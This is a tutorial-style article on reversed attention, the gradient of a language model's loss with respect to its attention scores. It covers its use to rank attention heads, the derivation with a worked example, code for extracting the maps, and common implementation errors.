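# Reversed attention as a measure of which attention heads matter for a language model's prediction

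## Attention heads, gradients and the question of which heads matter

A transformer language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) by passing the text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which work in parallel and move information from earlier tokens to later ones. Reversed attention is a matrix of gradients, one per head, that measures how the model's error on a chosen next token would change if the head spread its attention slightly differently. Katz and Wolf (2024) named the matrix in *Reversed Attention* and proposed its size as a sign of how much a head matters for a given prediction. Ordinary training already computes these gradients at every step as intermediate values, then discards them.

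### What an attention head computes

Katz and Wolf gave GPT2-xl, a model OpenAI released in 2019, the prompt "I like Italy and France, I visited the city of", and it continued with "Florence". To produce that answer, the model has to move information about Italy from the third word to the last, where it makes its prediction. Attention is the only mechanism in a transformer that mixes information between tokens (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, 2025).

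The model keeps one long vector per token, and each layer adds its results to that vector. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel through which a layer can use anything that earlier layers have added.

A head multiplies the vector $x_i$ of each token by three trained matrices, which gives a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$ is the raw query-key product, and it determines how strongly token $i$ draws on token $j$. The head divides it by $\sqrt{d_h}$, where $d_h$ is the length of the query vector, to keep the numbers in a moderate range. A causal mask then rules out every $j$ that comes after $i$, so no token draws on a later one. Finally the softmax function turns each row of scores into weights:

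$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_h})}$$

The weights in each row are positive and sum to one. If a token could attend to only three tokens, with scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The matrix $A$ is the head's forward attention.

The head uses these weights to mix the value vectors, $\sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, multiplies the mixture by an output projection $W_o$, and adds the result to the residual stream at token $i$. Elhage and colleagues point out that heads in the same layer run independently and their outputs add up. They also separate the choice of which tokens to draw on, given by $A$, from what the head copies, which depends on the values and $W_o$. $A$ therefore describes only part of what a head does. After the heads, a feed-forward block processes each token on its own, and after the last layer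 a decoding matrix turns the vector at "of" into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

### Loss, target token and gradient

Computing a gradient requires a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the model is. For next-token prediction, the usual loss is $L = -\log p(t)$, where $p(t)$ is the probability the model gives the target token $t$. If the model gives "Florence" a probability of 0.2, the loss with "Florence" as the target is 1.61; at 0.5 it would be 0.69. The experimenter chooses the target, which can differ from the model's own answer. Katz and Wolf also ran their Italy prompt with "Paris" and "Rome" as targets, and each target gives different gradients.

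The derivative of $L$ with respect to a number inside the model is the rate at which the loss changes as that number changes. If the derivative for one query-key product is −0.3, raising that product by 0.01 lowers the loss by about 0.003. This figure is approximate because the derivative gives the slope at the product's current value, and the slope may be quite different further away.

The backward pass computes all these derivatives in one sweep. It starts at the loss and works back layer by layer, using the chain rule to compute the derivative with respect to each layer's input from the derivative with respect to its output. For a weight matrix $W$ with input $x$ and output derivative $\delta$ (both row vectors), the gradient is the outer product $x^\top \delta$.

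Most people know gradients from training, where the backward pass is followed by the update $W \leftarrow W - \eta\,\partial L/\partial W$, with a small learning rate $\eta$. The update is a separate, optional step. Without it, the backward pass leaves the model unchanged and gives the experimenter a derivative for every weight. The experimenter can also keep the derivatives of intermediate quantities, such as the query-key products, and use all of these gradients as measurements.

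### What it can mean for a head to matter

GPT2-xl has 1,200 attention heads, each with its own attention matrix. Nobody can study that many matrices for every prompt, so anyone who wants to know how the model got from "Italy" to "Florence" needs a shortlist of heads.

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), an overview of experiments on heads, reports that a few heads are critical and most are dispensable. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models and switched off more than 12% of heads on average, choosing the heads separately for each input. Accuracy on the exam benchmark MMLU stayed within 1% of the original. In *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) found small sets of heads whose removal improves performance on a task.

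A ranking also produces a shortlist when there is no effect to find. *Characterize Then Distill* (2026) notes that a ranking of 1,600 heads "always has a top". At points in the text where the model was not making a decision, the paper's procedure still classified 309 heads as having a positive effect and 282 as having a negative one.

A ranking of heads depends on what "matters" means, and there are at least three possible definitions. Under the most familiar, a head matters if removing it changes the model's output. Researchers call this removal ablation, and they do it by replacing the head's output with zero, with an average, or with its output on another input. *Characterize Then Distill* uses the average and defines a head's importance as how much the model's decision margin shrinks when the head is ablated.

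One can also leave the head in place and measure how the output changes when its attention shifts. The gradient with respect to the query-key products measures this sensitivity, so reversed attention captures it. Sensitivity can disagree completely with the effect of removing the head. For example, a head might split its attention at "of" equally between "Italy" and "France", where full attention to "Italy" would raise the score for "Florence" by 1 and full attention to "France" would lower it by 1. These effects cancel, so removing the head changes nothing. But moving a tenth of the attention from "France" to "Italy" raises the score by 0.2, which puts the head near the top of a ranking by sensitivity. If both countries instead raised the score by 1, removing the head would lower the score by 1, but its sensitivity would be zero because shifting attention between the two countries would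 not change the score.

Finally, a head may matter in the sense that it can do the task alone or as one of a small set. One can test this by switching everything else off, or by copying the heads' outputs into a run on a different text and checking whether the model then makes the decision it made on the original text. *Characterize Then Distill* copies outputs between runs on different patients' notes. A head with a backup elsewhere in the model can pass such a test even though removing it has no noticeable effect, and a head at the end of a long chain can fail the test even though the model needs it for the task.

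*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) calls heads "causally sufficient" when perturbing their outputs changes the model's answers in a predictable way. This is a much weaker claim than saying the heads can perform the task on their own. In a separate test, the paper reports that ablating heads from the top of its ranking quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero, while ablating low-ranked heads from the same layers did so only after almost all heads had been removed.

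Katz and Wolf rank heads by sensitivity, then test the ranking by switching all heads off and restoring them in ranked order, which measures something close to sufficiency. Sensitivity and sufficiency are not mathematically guaranteed to agree, so experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

### Why attention weights are a poor guide

Ranking heads by $A$ itself would take the least computation, since the forward run has already produced it. But researchers disputed in 2019 whether attention weights explain anything.

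Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied recurrent networks that read a text in both directions and pass it through one attention layer. They first compared the attention on each word with a gradient-based measure of that word's importance. The rank correlation between the two (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation) averaged 0.37 on film reviews and about 0.1 on newsgroup posts. They then easily found different attention weights that barely changed the prediction. In one negative review, the trained attention seemed to focus on "waste", but weights that favoured "was" gave essentially the same prediction.

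Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They found the correlations convincing but disputed the swapping of weights. A network computes its attention with parameters trained alongside everything else, so replacing the weights by hand for one review does not show that any trained network would produce the new ones. They also argued that a second possible explanation does not make the first one false. Their own experiments gave mixed results. On one news dataset, making the attention uniform barely lowered the F1 score, from 0.964 to 0.960, so attention could hardly explain much there. But a simpler model that sees each word without its context did better when given trained attention weights than with weights it learned itself (0.753 against 0.699 on a medical dataset), so attention weights do carry some information about which words matter.

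Serrano and Smith (2019) ran the experiment most relevant to reversed attention in *Is Attention Interpretable?*. They erased items from the attention layer in ranked order until the classifier changed its decision, reasoning that a better ranking should need fewer erasures. Ranking by the gradient with respect to the attention weights generally beat ranking by the weights themselves. In 10 of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures for more than half of the test instances. Reversed attention uses the gradient one step further back, with respect to the attention scores before the softmax.

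All of these studies measured the importance of words in networks where a single attention map was tested, so they are only a warning about the heads of a GPT model. Newer evidence comes from language models. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined what happens when an instruction forbids a particular word. In the hardest cases, the share of attention on that word's mention in the instruction was 0.011 when the model used the word anyway and 0.012 when it complied. Those figures are averages over heads and could hide a difference in a few of them. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) examined individual heads and found that selecting them by the shape of their attention missed the ones the tasks most depended on. In one model, removing 32 heads selected this way lowered accuracy only from 42.5% to 39.5%.

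Another problem with ranking heads by their attention weights is that every row of $A$ sums to one, so a head that contributes nothing still has to put its attention somewhere, usually on the first token. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) gave the name "attention sink" to a token that receives a large share of the attention regardless of its relevance. They showed that a sink's position matters more than its meaning. When they let Llama-2-13B see only the most recent 1,024 tokens of a long book, its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 5,158. Also keeping the first four tokens lowered it to 5.40, and replacing those four with line breaks still gave 5.60.

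Sinks make up much of what an attention map shows. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) measured an average weight of 0.563 on the first position across most layers of the smallest GPT-2. Barbero and colleagues put the figure at almost 80% for a typical prompt in Llama 3.1 405B. Sinks have persisted even in models given a dedicated place to direct attention. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that the first token still acted as a sink in several heads after such a change, and *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) reports the same of DeepSeek-V4.

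A sink pattern often means that the head is inactive on this input, though it may be active on another. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the first token. The first token's value vector is very small, so the head then adds almost nothing. Yet the size of $A$ gives this inactive head nearly the highest possible score, because a row of weights has length 1 (the square root of its summed squares) when all the attention is on one token and $1/\sqrt{n}$ when it is spread evenly over $n$ tokens. Looking for sinks directly works better, but Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that first-token attention missed more than 7% of inactive heads on average. Of the 12 ways of spotting inactive heads they compared, the size of the head's output worked best.

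### The proposal of 2024

Katz and Wolf wrote out the full backward pass of an attention layer and noticed that the softmax step produces a matrix with the same layout as $A$, with one row and one column per token and only zeros above the diagonal. The derivative was already known, but as far as they could tell, no one had treated it as an attention map that one can plot and read. The published version, *Reversed Attention* (Katz and Wolf, 2025), appeared in April 2025 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference.

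One of their examples shows the appeal of reversed attention. They gave the Italy prompt to OPT-350m, which has 384 heads, and set "Paris" as the target. The head ranked eleventh by the size of its reversed attention already looked blank when plotted on the top head's colour scale. That head's forward attention was entirely on the first token.

They use the matrices in two ways. One is to rank heads by the size of their matrices, and the other is "attention patching", which adds averaged reversed attention to a model's forward attention to steer its answers. They claim the ranking is competitive with causal mediation, an established method that intervenes on heads one at a time, and takes much less computation. It needs one forward and one backward pass per example, while causal mediation needs a forward pass for every head. They say the method does not set a new state of the art, and they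 describe their 21 tasks as relatively simple and the results as a proof of concept. They also concede that other methods might do as well or better, particularly those based on gradients, none of which they tested.

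## Computing a reversed attention map

The backward pass from the loss to a head's raw query-key products goes through the head's output projection, then the weighted mixture of value vectors, then the softmax. Automatic differentiation software does all of this in one call, but following the algebra helps avoid the usual mistakes of stopping one step early or losing a constant, which are hard to notice because the resulting matrix still looks plausible.

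### From the loss to the attention weights

For one head of width $d_h$, with all vectors written as rows, the output at token $i$ before the head's output projection $W_o$ is $o_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j$. In GPT2-xl, $d_h = 64$ and a residual stream vector has 1,600 entries, so $W_o$ is a 64 × 1,600 matrix.

The backward pass starts at the logits, the raw scores that a final softmax turns into token probabilities. The derivative of the loss with respect to each token's logit is the token's probability, minus one if the token is the target (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025, *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*). If the target is "Florence" and has a probability of 0.2, the derivative for its logit is −0.8, and the derivative for another city with a probability of 0.1 is +0.1. Applying the chain rule back through the layers gives $\delta_i$, the derivative of the loss with respect to what the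 attention layer adds at token $i$. $\delta_i$ accounts for every later route from token $i$ to the prediction, including routes through heads in later layers.

All heads in a layer share the same $\delta_i$, but each has its own $W_o$ and therefore its own error signal:

$$e_i = \delta_i W_o^\top$$

The error signal has $d_h$ entries, and a small change $\Delta$ in the head's output changes the loss by about $e_i \cdot \Delta$. Raising the attention weight $A_{ij}$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ adds $\varepsilon v_j$ to the output, so the derivative with respect to the weight is a dot product:

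$$E_{ij} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial A_{ij}} = e_i \cdot v_j$$

In the original paper, Katz and Wolf write the product differently, as $e^j V$, but with one value vector per row of $V$, the dimensions only match for $e^j V^\top$. Their equation for all tokens at once subtracts a "diag" term from a transposed matrix. This is correct if "diag" means a list of row means, each subtracted from the matching row, but wrong if it means a diagonal matrix.

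### Through the softmax

$E$ is not yet reversed attention. A head has no way of raising one attention weight on its own, since each row has to sum to one. Raising the product $q_i \cdot k_j$ raises $A_{ij}$ and lowers every other weight in the row. Litman (2025), in *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport*, works out the two cases with the quotient rule:

$$\frac{\partial A_{ij}}{\partial (q_i \cdot k_j)} = \frac{A_{ij}(1 - A_{ij})}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad \frac{\partial A_{ik}}{\partial (q_i \cdot k_j)} = -\frac{A_{ik}A_{ij}}{\sqrt{d_h}} \quad (k \neq j)$$

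The effect on the loss is the sum of all these changes in weight, each multiplied by its own $E_{ik}$. Collecting the terms gives the formula for reversed attention:

$$R_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij}\,(E_{ij} - m_i)}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad m_i = \sum_k A_{ik}E_{ik}$$

The number $m_i$ is the average of $E$ along row $i$, weighted by the head's attention. So $R_{ij}$ depends on how $E_{ij}$ compares with this average and on how much attention token $j$ gets. Both Litman and Agarwal et al. connect this to reinforcement learning, where a common update rule uses the advantage, which is the difference between an action's reward and the average reward under the current policy. In this analogy, the actions are the tokens a head can attend to and the policy is $A$.

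*FlashAttention* (2022), which describes a fast, memory-saving way to compute attention, points out that $\sum_k A_{ik}(e_i \cdot v_k) = e_i \cdot \sum_k A_{ik} v_k$, so the row mean is the dot product of the error signal and the head's output, $m_i = e_i \cdot o_i$. The paper uses this identity to avoid summing over a long row. It also provides a check on whether $A$, $E$ and $e$ come from the same head.

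### One row by hand

Suppose token 3 attends to tokens 1, 2 and 3 with weights $A = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$, and the dot products of its error signal with the three value vectors are $E = (0.5, -2.0, 0.1)$. The row mean is

$$m = 0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times (-2.0) + 0.1 \times 0.1 = -0.04$$

Subtracting the mean from $E$ gives $(0.54, -1.96, 0.14)$, and multiplying by $A$ gives the row of $R$ before scaling:

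$$(0.378,\ -0.392,\ 0.014)$$

The row's entries sum to zero, as they should, and its length is about 0.545. For a head of width 64, dividing by $\sqrt{64} = 8$ gives $(0.047, -0.049, 0.002)$, with a length of 0.068.

The entry for token 2 also follows from Litman's two cases. Again leaving out the scaling, token 2 gains weight at a rate of $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$ per unit increase in its product, while token 1 loses 0.14 and token 3 loses 0.02. Multiplying these changes by the matching entries of $E$ and adding the results gives $-0.07 - 0.32 - 0.002 = -0.392$.

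One can also check the gradient without calculus. Raising the score of token 2 by 0.1 and recomputing the softmax gives weights of $(0.686, 0.216, 0.098)$, and the weighted sum of $E$ falls from −0.0400 to −0.0804. The gradient predicts a fall of 0.0392, and the actual fall is 0.0404. With a step of 0.01, the two nearly agree (0.00392 and 0.00393). In a real model, the same test means slightly changing one query-key product, running the model again and comparing the losses, which is slow but doesn't rely on the algebra.

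$R$ can also differ greatly from the matrices used to compute it. In the example, token 1 has most of the attention and token 2 has by far the largest $E$, but their entries in $R$ are almost equal in size.

### Why it counts as a kind of attention

In the forward run, a head multiplies $A$ by the value vectors. The backward pass uses $R$ in a similar way on queries and keys. Since the derivative of $q_i \cdot k_j$ with respect to $q_i$ is simply $k_j$, the chain rule gives

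$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial q_i} = \sum_j R_{ij}k_j, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial k_j} = \sum_i R_{ij}q_i$$

or, for all tokens at once, $RK$ for the queries and $R^\top Q$ for the keys. If the three keys in the example were $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$, the query's gradient before scaling would be $(0.392, -0.378)$. Multiplying these gradients by the inputs of the layer then gives the gradients of the trained query and key matrices.

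This is the main reason Katz and Wolf call $R$ an attention matrix, but they also list other similarities to $A$. Each entry of $E$ is a score for an error signal and a value vector, much as each raw query-key product is a score for a query and a key. Normalising each row of $E$ then gives $R$, as applying the softmax to each row of query-key products gives $A$. $R$ is also zero above the diagonal, because each entry has a factor $A_{ij}$ and the causal mask sets those weights to zero.

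Unlike the rows of $A$, which each sum to one, the rows of $R$ each sum to zero, since $\sum_j A_{ij}(E_{ij} - m_i) = m_i - m_i$. The sum is zero because adding the same number to every score in a row doesn't change the softmax, and so can't change the loss. A row of $R$ that isn't entirely zero must therefore have both positive and negative entries, where a negative entry means that a higher product would lower the loss. Because of these row sums, $AV$ is an average of value vectors while $RK$ is a weighted difference between keys, and adding the same vector to every key wouldn't change $RK$.

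The first row of $R$ is always zero because the first token can attend only to itself. Its attention weight is therefore one whatever the score, and $E_{11} - m_1 = 0$.

The parallel also leaves out the head's value and output matrices. The gradient of a value vector is $\sum_i A_{ij}e_i$, which uses forward attention, not $R$. Katz and Wolf argue that scores near zero in $R$ lead to gradients near zero, but this holds only for the query and key matrices. A head whose scores in $R$ are all near zero can still have large gradients in its value and output matrices.

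### What the formula hides and what it guarantees

A blank map can come from the softmax alone. In a row with two tokens and a weight of $a$ on the first of them, the formula reduces to

$$R_{i1} = -R_{i2} = \frac{a(1-a)(E_{i1} - E_{i2})}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

The factor $a(1-a)$ is 0.25 when the head splits its attention evenly and 0.0099 when it puts 99% on one token, so the same values and error signal give a map about 25 times weaker in the second case. The blank head in OPT-350m put all its forward attention on the first token, so its reversed map had to be blank whatever $E$ was. The blank map is consistent with the head being inactive on that prompt, but it would also be blank if the head were copying something essential from the first token.

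A single entry can also be small because its token has little attention weight. If a token has a weight of 0.001 and an $E$ of −10 in a row with a mean near zero, its entry is only about −0.01 before scaling. Full attention on that token might lower the loss a great deal, but $R$ measures the effect of small changes in the score, and a small change would barely move the weight. $R$ is therefore a poor tool for finding tokens that a head should have attended to but didn't.

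$R$ also depends on $E$ only through differences within a row. Adding a constant to every $E_{ij}$ in the row raises $m_i$ by the same constant and leaves $R$ unchanged. This is why the head in the earlier example had zero sensitivity when "Italy" and "France" were equally helpful.

One advantage of $R$ is that it doesn't depend on some arbitrary choices in how a model stores its weights. Doubling a head's value matrix and halving its output matrix doesn't change the model's output. It halves $e_i$ and doubles $v_j$, so $E$ stays the same. Doubling the queries and halving the keys doesn't change their dot products, so $R$ stays the same, but the gradients of the query and key matrices both change. A ranking by the size of those gradients would therefore depend on a detail that doesn't affect the model's behaviour.

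If the loss involves only the prediction after the final token, the last layer's output at earlier tokens cannot affect the loss. The error signals at those tokens are therefore zero, and every row of $R$ in that layer except the last is exactly zero. In earlier layers the other rows can be nonzero, because later heads read from those positions. Katz and Wolf show a head from layer 11 of GPT2-small and remark that the row of the last token, "of", dominates. GPT2-small has twelve layers, so if they count from zero, as the usual code does, layer 11 is the last one and the other rows had to be zero.

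### Getting the map out of a real model

In practice, one runs the model on a prompt, computes the loss for the chosen target, and asks the software for the gradient of the scores that go into each softmax. In PyTorch, the library most researchers use for this, the core of it takes a few lines:

```python
model.eval()                # turns dropout off
logits = model(tokens)      # hooks put each layer's pre-softmax scores in `scores`
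loss = -logits[0, -1].log_softmax(-1)[target]
grads = torch.autograd.grad(loss, scores)
R = [g / d_h**0.5 for g in grads]
```

This script has no optimiser, so the weights can't change. The call returns gradients only for the scores and accumulates none for the weights. The last line includes a division because the scores that enter the softmax already include the factor $1/\sqrt{d_h}$.

A hook is a function that the software runs whenever it computes a particular tensor. TransformerLens, a library for studying the internals of language models, has hooks at many points, and its guide *The Hook System* shows how to access gradients in the backward pass. The relevant tensor is `attn_scores`, which *transformer_lens.components.attention* defines as the query-key dot product immediately before the softmax. Its axes are prompt, head, query position and key position, in that order, so each row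 corresponds to the attending token.

Dropout, which randomly switches off some attention weights during training, should be off. With dropout on, the head mixes values using only the remaining weights, so the plain formula for $E$ no longer holds and the map changes from run to run. When several prompts go through the model together, summing their losses is better than averaging them. Averaging over 25 prompts makes every map 25 times smaller, which distorts comparisons between batches of different sizes.

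The $R$ matrices take little memory for a short prompt. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, GPT2-xl's 1,200 heads have 1.2 billion entries of $R$, which take up 4.8 gigabytes at four bytes each. Someone who only wants to rank the heads can compute each matrix's norm immediately and then discard the matrix.

### The usual mistakes

The easiest mistake is to capture the gradient on the wrong side of the softmax. Libraries often return $A$ for plotting, and keeping the gradient of that tensor gives $E$, not $R$. The two matrices have the same shape and both have signed entries, but their values can differ greatly. In the worked example, the row of $E$ has a length of 2.06 and sums to −1.4. When a head puts all its attention on one token, $R$ is zero but $E$ can be any size. The formula can still compute $R$ from $A$ and $E$ in one line.

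Fused attention kernels cause a different problem, because they never store the full matrices for a hook to read. These GPU programs compute the whole attention step in small blocks, and *FlashAttention* reports running two to four times faster than standard attention this way. The backward pass works in blocks too. As Givans, Crawshaw and Liu (2026) describe it in *FlashBoB*, the kernel keeps the head's output and two numbers per row, one of which is the row mean $m_i$. It rebuilds pieces of $A$ as needed and never writes out $A$, $E$ or the gradient of the scores in full.

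The simple solution is to switch to the plain implementation of attention. Katz and Wolf used the Transformers library, from the company Hugging Face, for all their models. The library includes a plain implementation called "eager", which Hugging Face's *Attention Interface* describes as simple matrix multiplication without any optimisation. Hugging Face's *Attention backends* explains that basic attention holds the full matrix in memory, which is necessary here, though it is a drawback for most users. The user selects "eager" with the `attn_implementation` argument when loading the model.

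One can also keep the fused kernel and rebuild the map afterwards. The queries, keys and values still exist as ordinary tensors, and so does the gradient at the input of the output projection, which contains the error signals of all the heads side by side. After recomputing $A$ from the queries and keys, the rest is short:

```python
E = e @ v.transpose(-1, -2)
m = (A * E).sum(-1, keepdim=True)
R = A * (E - m) / d_h**0.5
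```

Computing a reversed attention map works best with 32-bit numbers. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) describes a kernel that uses the same softmax gradient but rebuilds the probabilities from heavily rounded queries and keys. It stores the error signal in an 8-bit format with two fraction bits, which has no values between 1 and 1.25. Training may still work with this rounding, but the map depends on small differences between $E_{ij}$ and $m_i$, so it would probably be inaccurate, especially for heads with weak maps.

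A custom attention function that captures the scores needs a matching mask function. Without one, registering the attention function silently removes the causal mask, according to Hugging Face's *Warn about forgetting attention mask functions*, a change to the library's documentation. The model can then attend to later tokens, so every map describes a different computation from the one under study.

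The factor $\sqrt{d_h}$ causes confusion because the literature has no standard notation for it. Katz and Wolf, like Litman, differentiate with respect to the raw product $q_i \cdot k_j$, so their gradient contains $1/\sqrt{d_h}$. Agarwal et al. and Givans et al. differentiate with respect to the scaled score, so the factor appears only later, in the gradients of the queries and keys. The symbol $\tau$ adds to the confusion because it stands for $\sqrt{d_h}$ in Litman's application to transformers and for $1/\sqrt{d_h}$ in *FlashBoB*.

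In most models, confusing the two gradients doesn't affect the ranking of heads, because all heads have the same width and every map is off by the same factor. It does matter for comparing models with different head widths, and for attention patching, where the size of $R$ sets the strength of the patch. It also matters in models with an extra scaling factor that depends on the layer. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/*, an annotated listing of the library's source code, mentions a family of GPT-2 models that multiply their scores by $1/(\text{layer number} + 1)$, counting layers from zero. In a twelve-layer model of this kind, the error inflates the last layer's maps twelvefold relative to the first layer's, which changes the ranking.

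### Checking the result

The quickest check is that each row sums to zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, each sum should be tiny compared with the largest entries in its row. If the columns sum to zero but the rows don't, the axes are probably swapped. A captured $E$ will almost always fail this check too.

But many errors pass this check. Any multiple of $R$ also has zero row sums, so the check doesn't detect a missing $\sqrt{d_h}$. It doesn't detect a missing causal mask either, because the rows sum to zero with or without one. That error can be found by checking for non-zero entries above the diagonal. A wrong target also passes, because it produces a valid map for that target.

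The best single test of the formula is to multiply $R$ by the keys and compare the product with the query gradients that the software computes automatically. A scaling error makes the two differ by a constant ratio, which is 8 for a head of width 64, while matching heads to the wrong keys makes them disagree without a constant ratio. Comparing $m_i$ with $e_i \cdot o_i$ similarly checks the values and the error signals. Blank rows in the last layer confirm that the loss covers only the final prediction.

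### Rotary embeddings and shared keys

The derivation so far covers GPT-2 and OPT, which add position information to the token vectors at the start. Katz and Wolf leave rotary position embeddings out of their mathematics, but they also test GPT-J and Llama 2, which use them. A rotary model turns each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, just before taking the dot product. Writing $\Theta_i$ for the rotation at position $i$, the product becomes

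$$(q_i\Theta_i) \cdot (k_j\Theta_j)$$

which depends on the two positions only through the distance between them.

The formula for $R$ stays the same because it needs only $A$ and $E$, and the rotation affects neither the softmax nor the value vectors. The step from $R$ to the query and key gradients does change. Multiplying $R$ by the rotated keys gives the gradient of the rotated query, which must be rotated back with $\Theta_i^\top$ to get the gradient of $q_i$. Running the test above with unrotated keys will therefore produce a mismatch even when $R$ is correct.

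Biases and masks don't complicate the computation either. Some models add a distance penalty to each score, but its derivative is zero because it doesn't depend on the query-key product. If a mask limits attention to a window of recent tokens, the sums run over only those tokens.

Grouped-query attention needs more care because several query heads share one set of keys and values, which saves memory when the model generates text. Each query head still has its own queries, its own $A$ and its own part of the output projection, so it also has its own $R$. Givans and colleagues note that the single-head analysis extends naturally to this case. The code must match each query head with the right shared values before computing $E$, and pairing them in the wrong order raises no error message.

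The gradient of a shared key is the sum of $R^\top Q$ over all the heads in its group. Two heads' contributions to this sum may cancel even if both heads have strong maps. A small key gradient is therefore weak evidence about the individual heads, which can still be compared using their separate maps. Katz and Wolf's experiments don't test this because the models they used (GPT2-xl, OPT-1.3B, GPT-J and the 7B version of Llama 2) all give each head its own keys and values.

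The rows of $R$ don't generally sum to zero in the few models whose softmax has an extra slot that belongs to no token and has no value vector. If that slot takes a share $a_0$ of the attention at token $i$, the formula for the real tokens still holds, but their entries in $R$ sum to $a_0 m_i/\sqrt{d_h}$. The first row need not be zero either, because the first token can divide its attention between itself and the slot. Including the slot as an extra column, with an $E$ of zero, makes the rows sum to zero again.

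## Reading a map and testing the reading

An entry $R_{ij}$ is the rate at which the loss changes as the product of query $i$ and key $j$ rises. If the entry is negative, raising the product slightly would lower the loss, so the target token would become more likely if token $i$ attended slightly more to token $j$. If it is positive, raising the product would make the target less likely. Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, so it would raise the products with negative entries and lower those with positive ones.

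### Signs, colours and scores

In one sentence of their paper, Katz and Wolf reverse this rule. They write that positive scores move the model's weights towards the queries and keys that produced them, because the update has a minus sign. The minus sign has the opposite effect, because a query's gradient is a sum of keys, each multiplied by its entry in $R$, and subtracting a positive multiple of a key moves the query away from that key. Other parts of the paper follow the correct rule. In the caption of a diagram of one update, a query and a key with a negative score move towards each other. In the appendix, Katz and Wolf interpret a positive score on "Italy" and a negative one on "France" as meaning that training would strengthen the link to "France".

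The colours are also easy to misread. In the paper's opening example, the token that would gain influence is red and the token that would lose influence is blue. Many plotting tools use red for positive numbers, so a reader used to them would read the map backwards. It is safer to print a few entries and check their signs.

The rule also applies to scores, which don't always move in the same direction as attention weights. The row worked out by hand earlier had weights of $(0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$ and, before scaling, a row of $R$ equal to $(0.378, -0.392, 0.014)$. Subtracting that row from the head's scaled scores and recomputing the softmax gives weights of $(0.549, 0.339, 0.113)$. Token 3's score fell slightly, as its positive entry implies, but its weight rose from 0.100 to 0.113 because token 1's score fell much more. A small positive entry is therefore poor evidence that a token would get less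 attention.

Training changes the query and key matrices, so it can't set each score separately. Katz and Wolf show that if only one token, with input $x$, contributes to an update, passing $x$ through the updated matrix shifts the output by $-\eta\lVert x\rVert^2$ times the gradient at that output, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The query therefore moves towards keys with negative entries and away from keys with positive ones, but the same move can change its product with every key. If token 3's key pointed in the same direction as token 2's, moving the query towards token 2's key would raise both products, even though token 3's entry is positive. The keys and the rest of the model change too. A map therefore gives the exact slope of the loss with respect to each score, but only a rough forecast of how a training step would change the attention.

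### Better or worse than the row's average

The advantage that Litman and Agarwal and colleagues define is the gap between $E_{ij}$ and the row mean $m_i$, with its sign flipped so that a positive advantage is good. Litman defines the utility of attending to token $j$ as $-E_{ij}$, the rate at which the loss falls as that attention weight grows. The advantage is the utility minus its average under the head's current attention, so

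$$R_{ij} = -\frac{A_{ij}}{\sqrt{d_h}} \times \text{advantage}_{ij}$$

An entry in $R$ is negative when its token is better than what the head currently gets from the row as a whole, and positive when it is worse.

Agarwal and colleagues call $E_{ij}$ the "compatibility" between an error signal and a value vector. The term can mislead, because high compatibility is harmful. The error signal points in the direction that increases the loss, so gradient descent lowers the score of a highly compatible value.

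The reinforcement learning rule in Litman's comparison is REINFORCE with an average reward as a baseline. REINFORCE samples actions at random and learns from the rewards, and the baseline makes its estimates less noisy. An attention head instead mixes all the tokens at once, and the backward pass computes every $E_{ij}$ exactly, so there is no noise to reduce. The average in $R$ comes from the softmax, so the "better or worse than average" reading doesn't depend on the analogy.

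A positive entry in $R$ means that a token is worse than the row's average, but the token isn't necessarily harmful. Suppose a head splits its attention equally between "Italy" and "France", with $E$ equal to −3 for "Italy" and −1 for "France". Both tokens help the target. The row mean is −2, so before scaling "Italy" gets an entry of −0.5 and "France" gets +0.5. The map makes "France" look like a token the head should attend to less, although it is only less useful than "Italy". Conversely, if every token in the row raises the loss, the least bad one still gets a negative entry. Plotting $E$ next to $R$ distinguishes these cases, which $R$ alone can't do, and $E$ is already available from the same backward pass.

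Attention sinks can be misleading in a related way. Suppose a head puts 90% of its attention on the first token, 5% on "tomato" and the remaining 5% on other tokens. Let $E$ be −2 for "tomato" and zero for everything else, which is realistic for the first token if its value vector is tiny. The attention-weighted row mean is −0.1. Before scaling, "tomato" gets an entry of −0.095, the first token gets +0.090 and the other tokens get +0.005 in total. The first token has one of the two strongest entries in the row, although adding a little more of its value vector wouldn't change the loss. Its entry is large and positive because shifting attention from it to "tomato" would lower the loss.

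Agarwal and colleagues describe what would happen to such a head over many training steps. A token that is better than average gains attention, so its value vector receives a larger share of the query's error signal. Training then makes the value more useful to the query, which further increases the token's advantage. They argue that heads specialise through this feedback loop. $R$ shows only the first half of the loop, because the gradients of the value vectors depend on forward attention.

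### The same prompt with different targets

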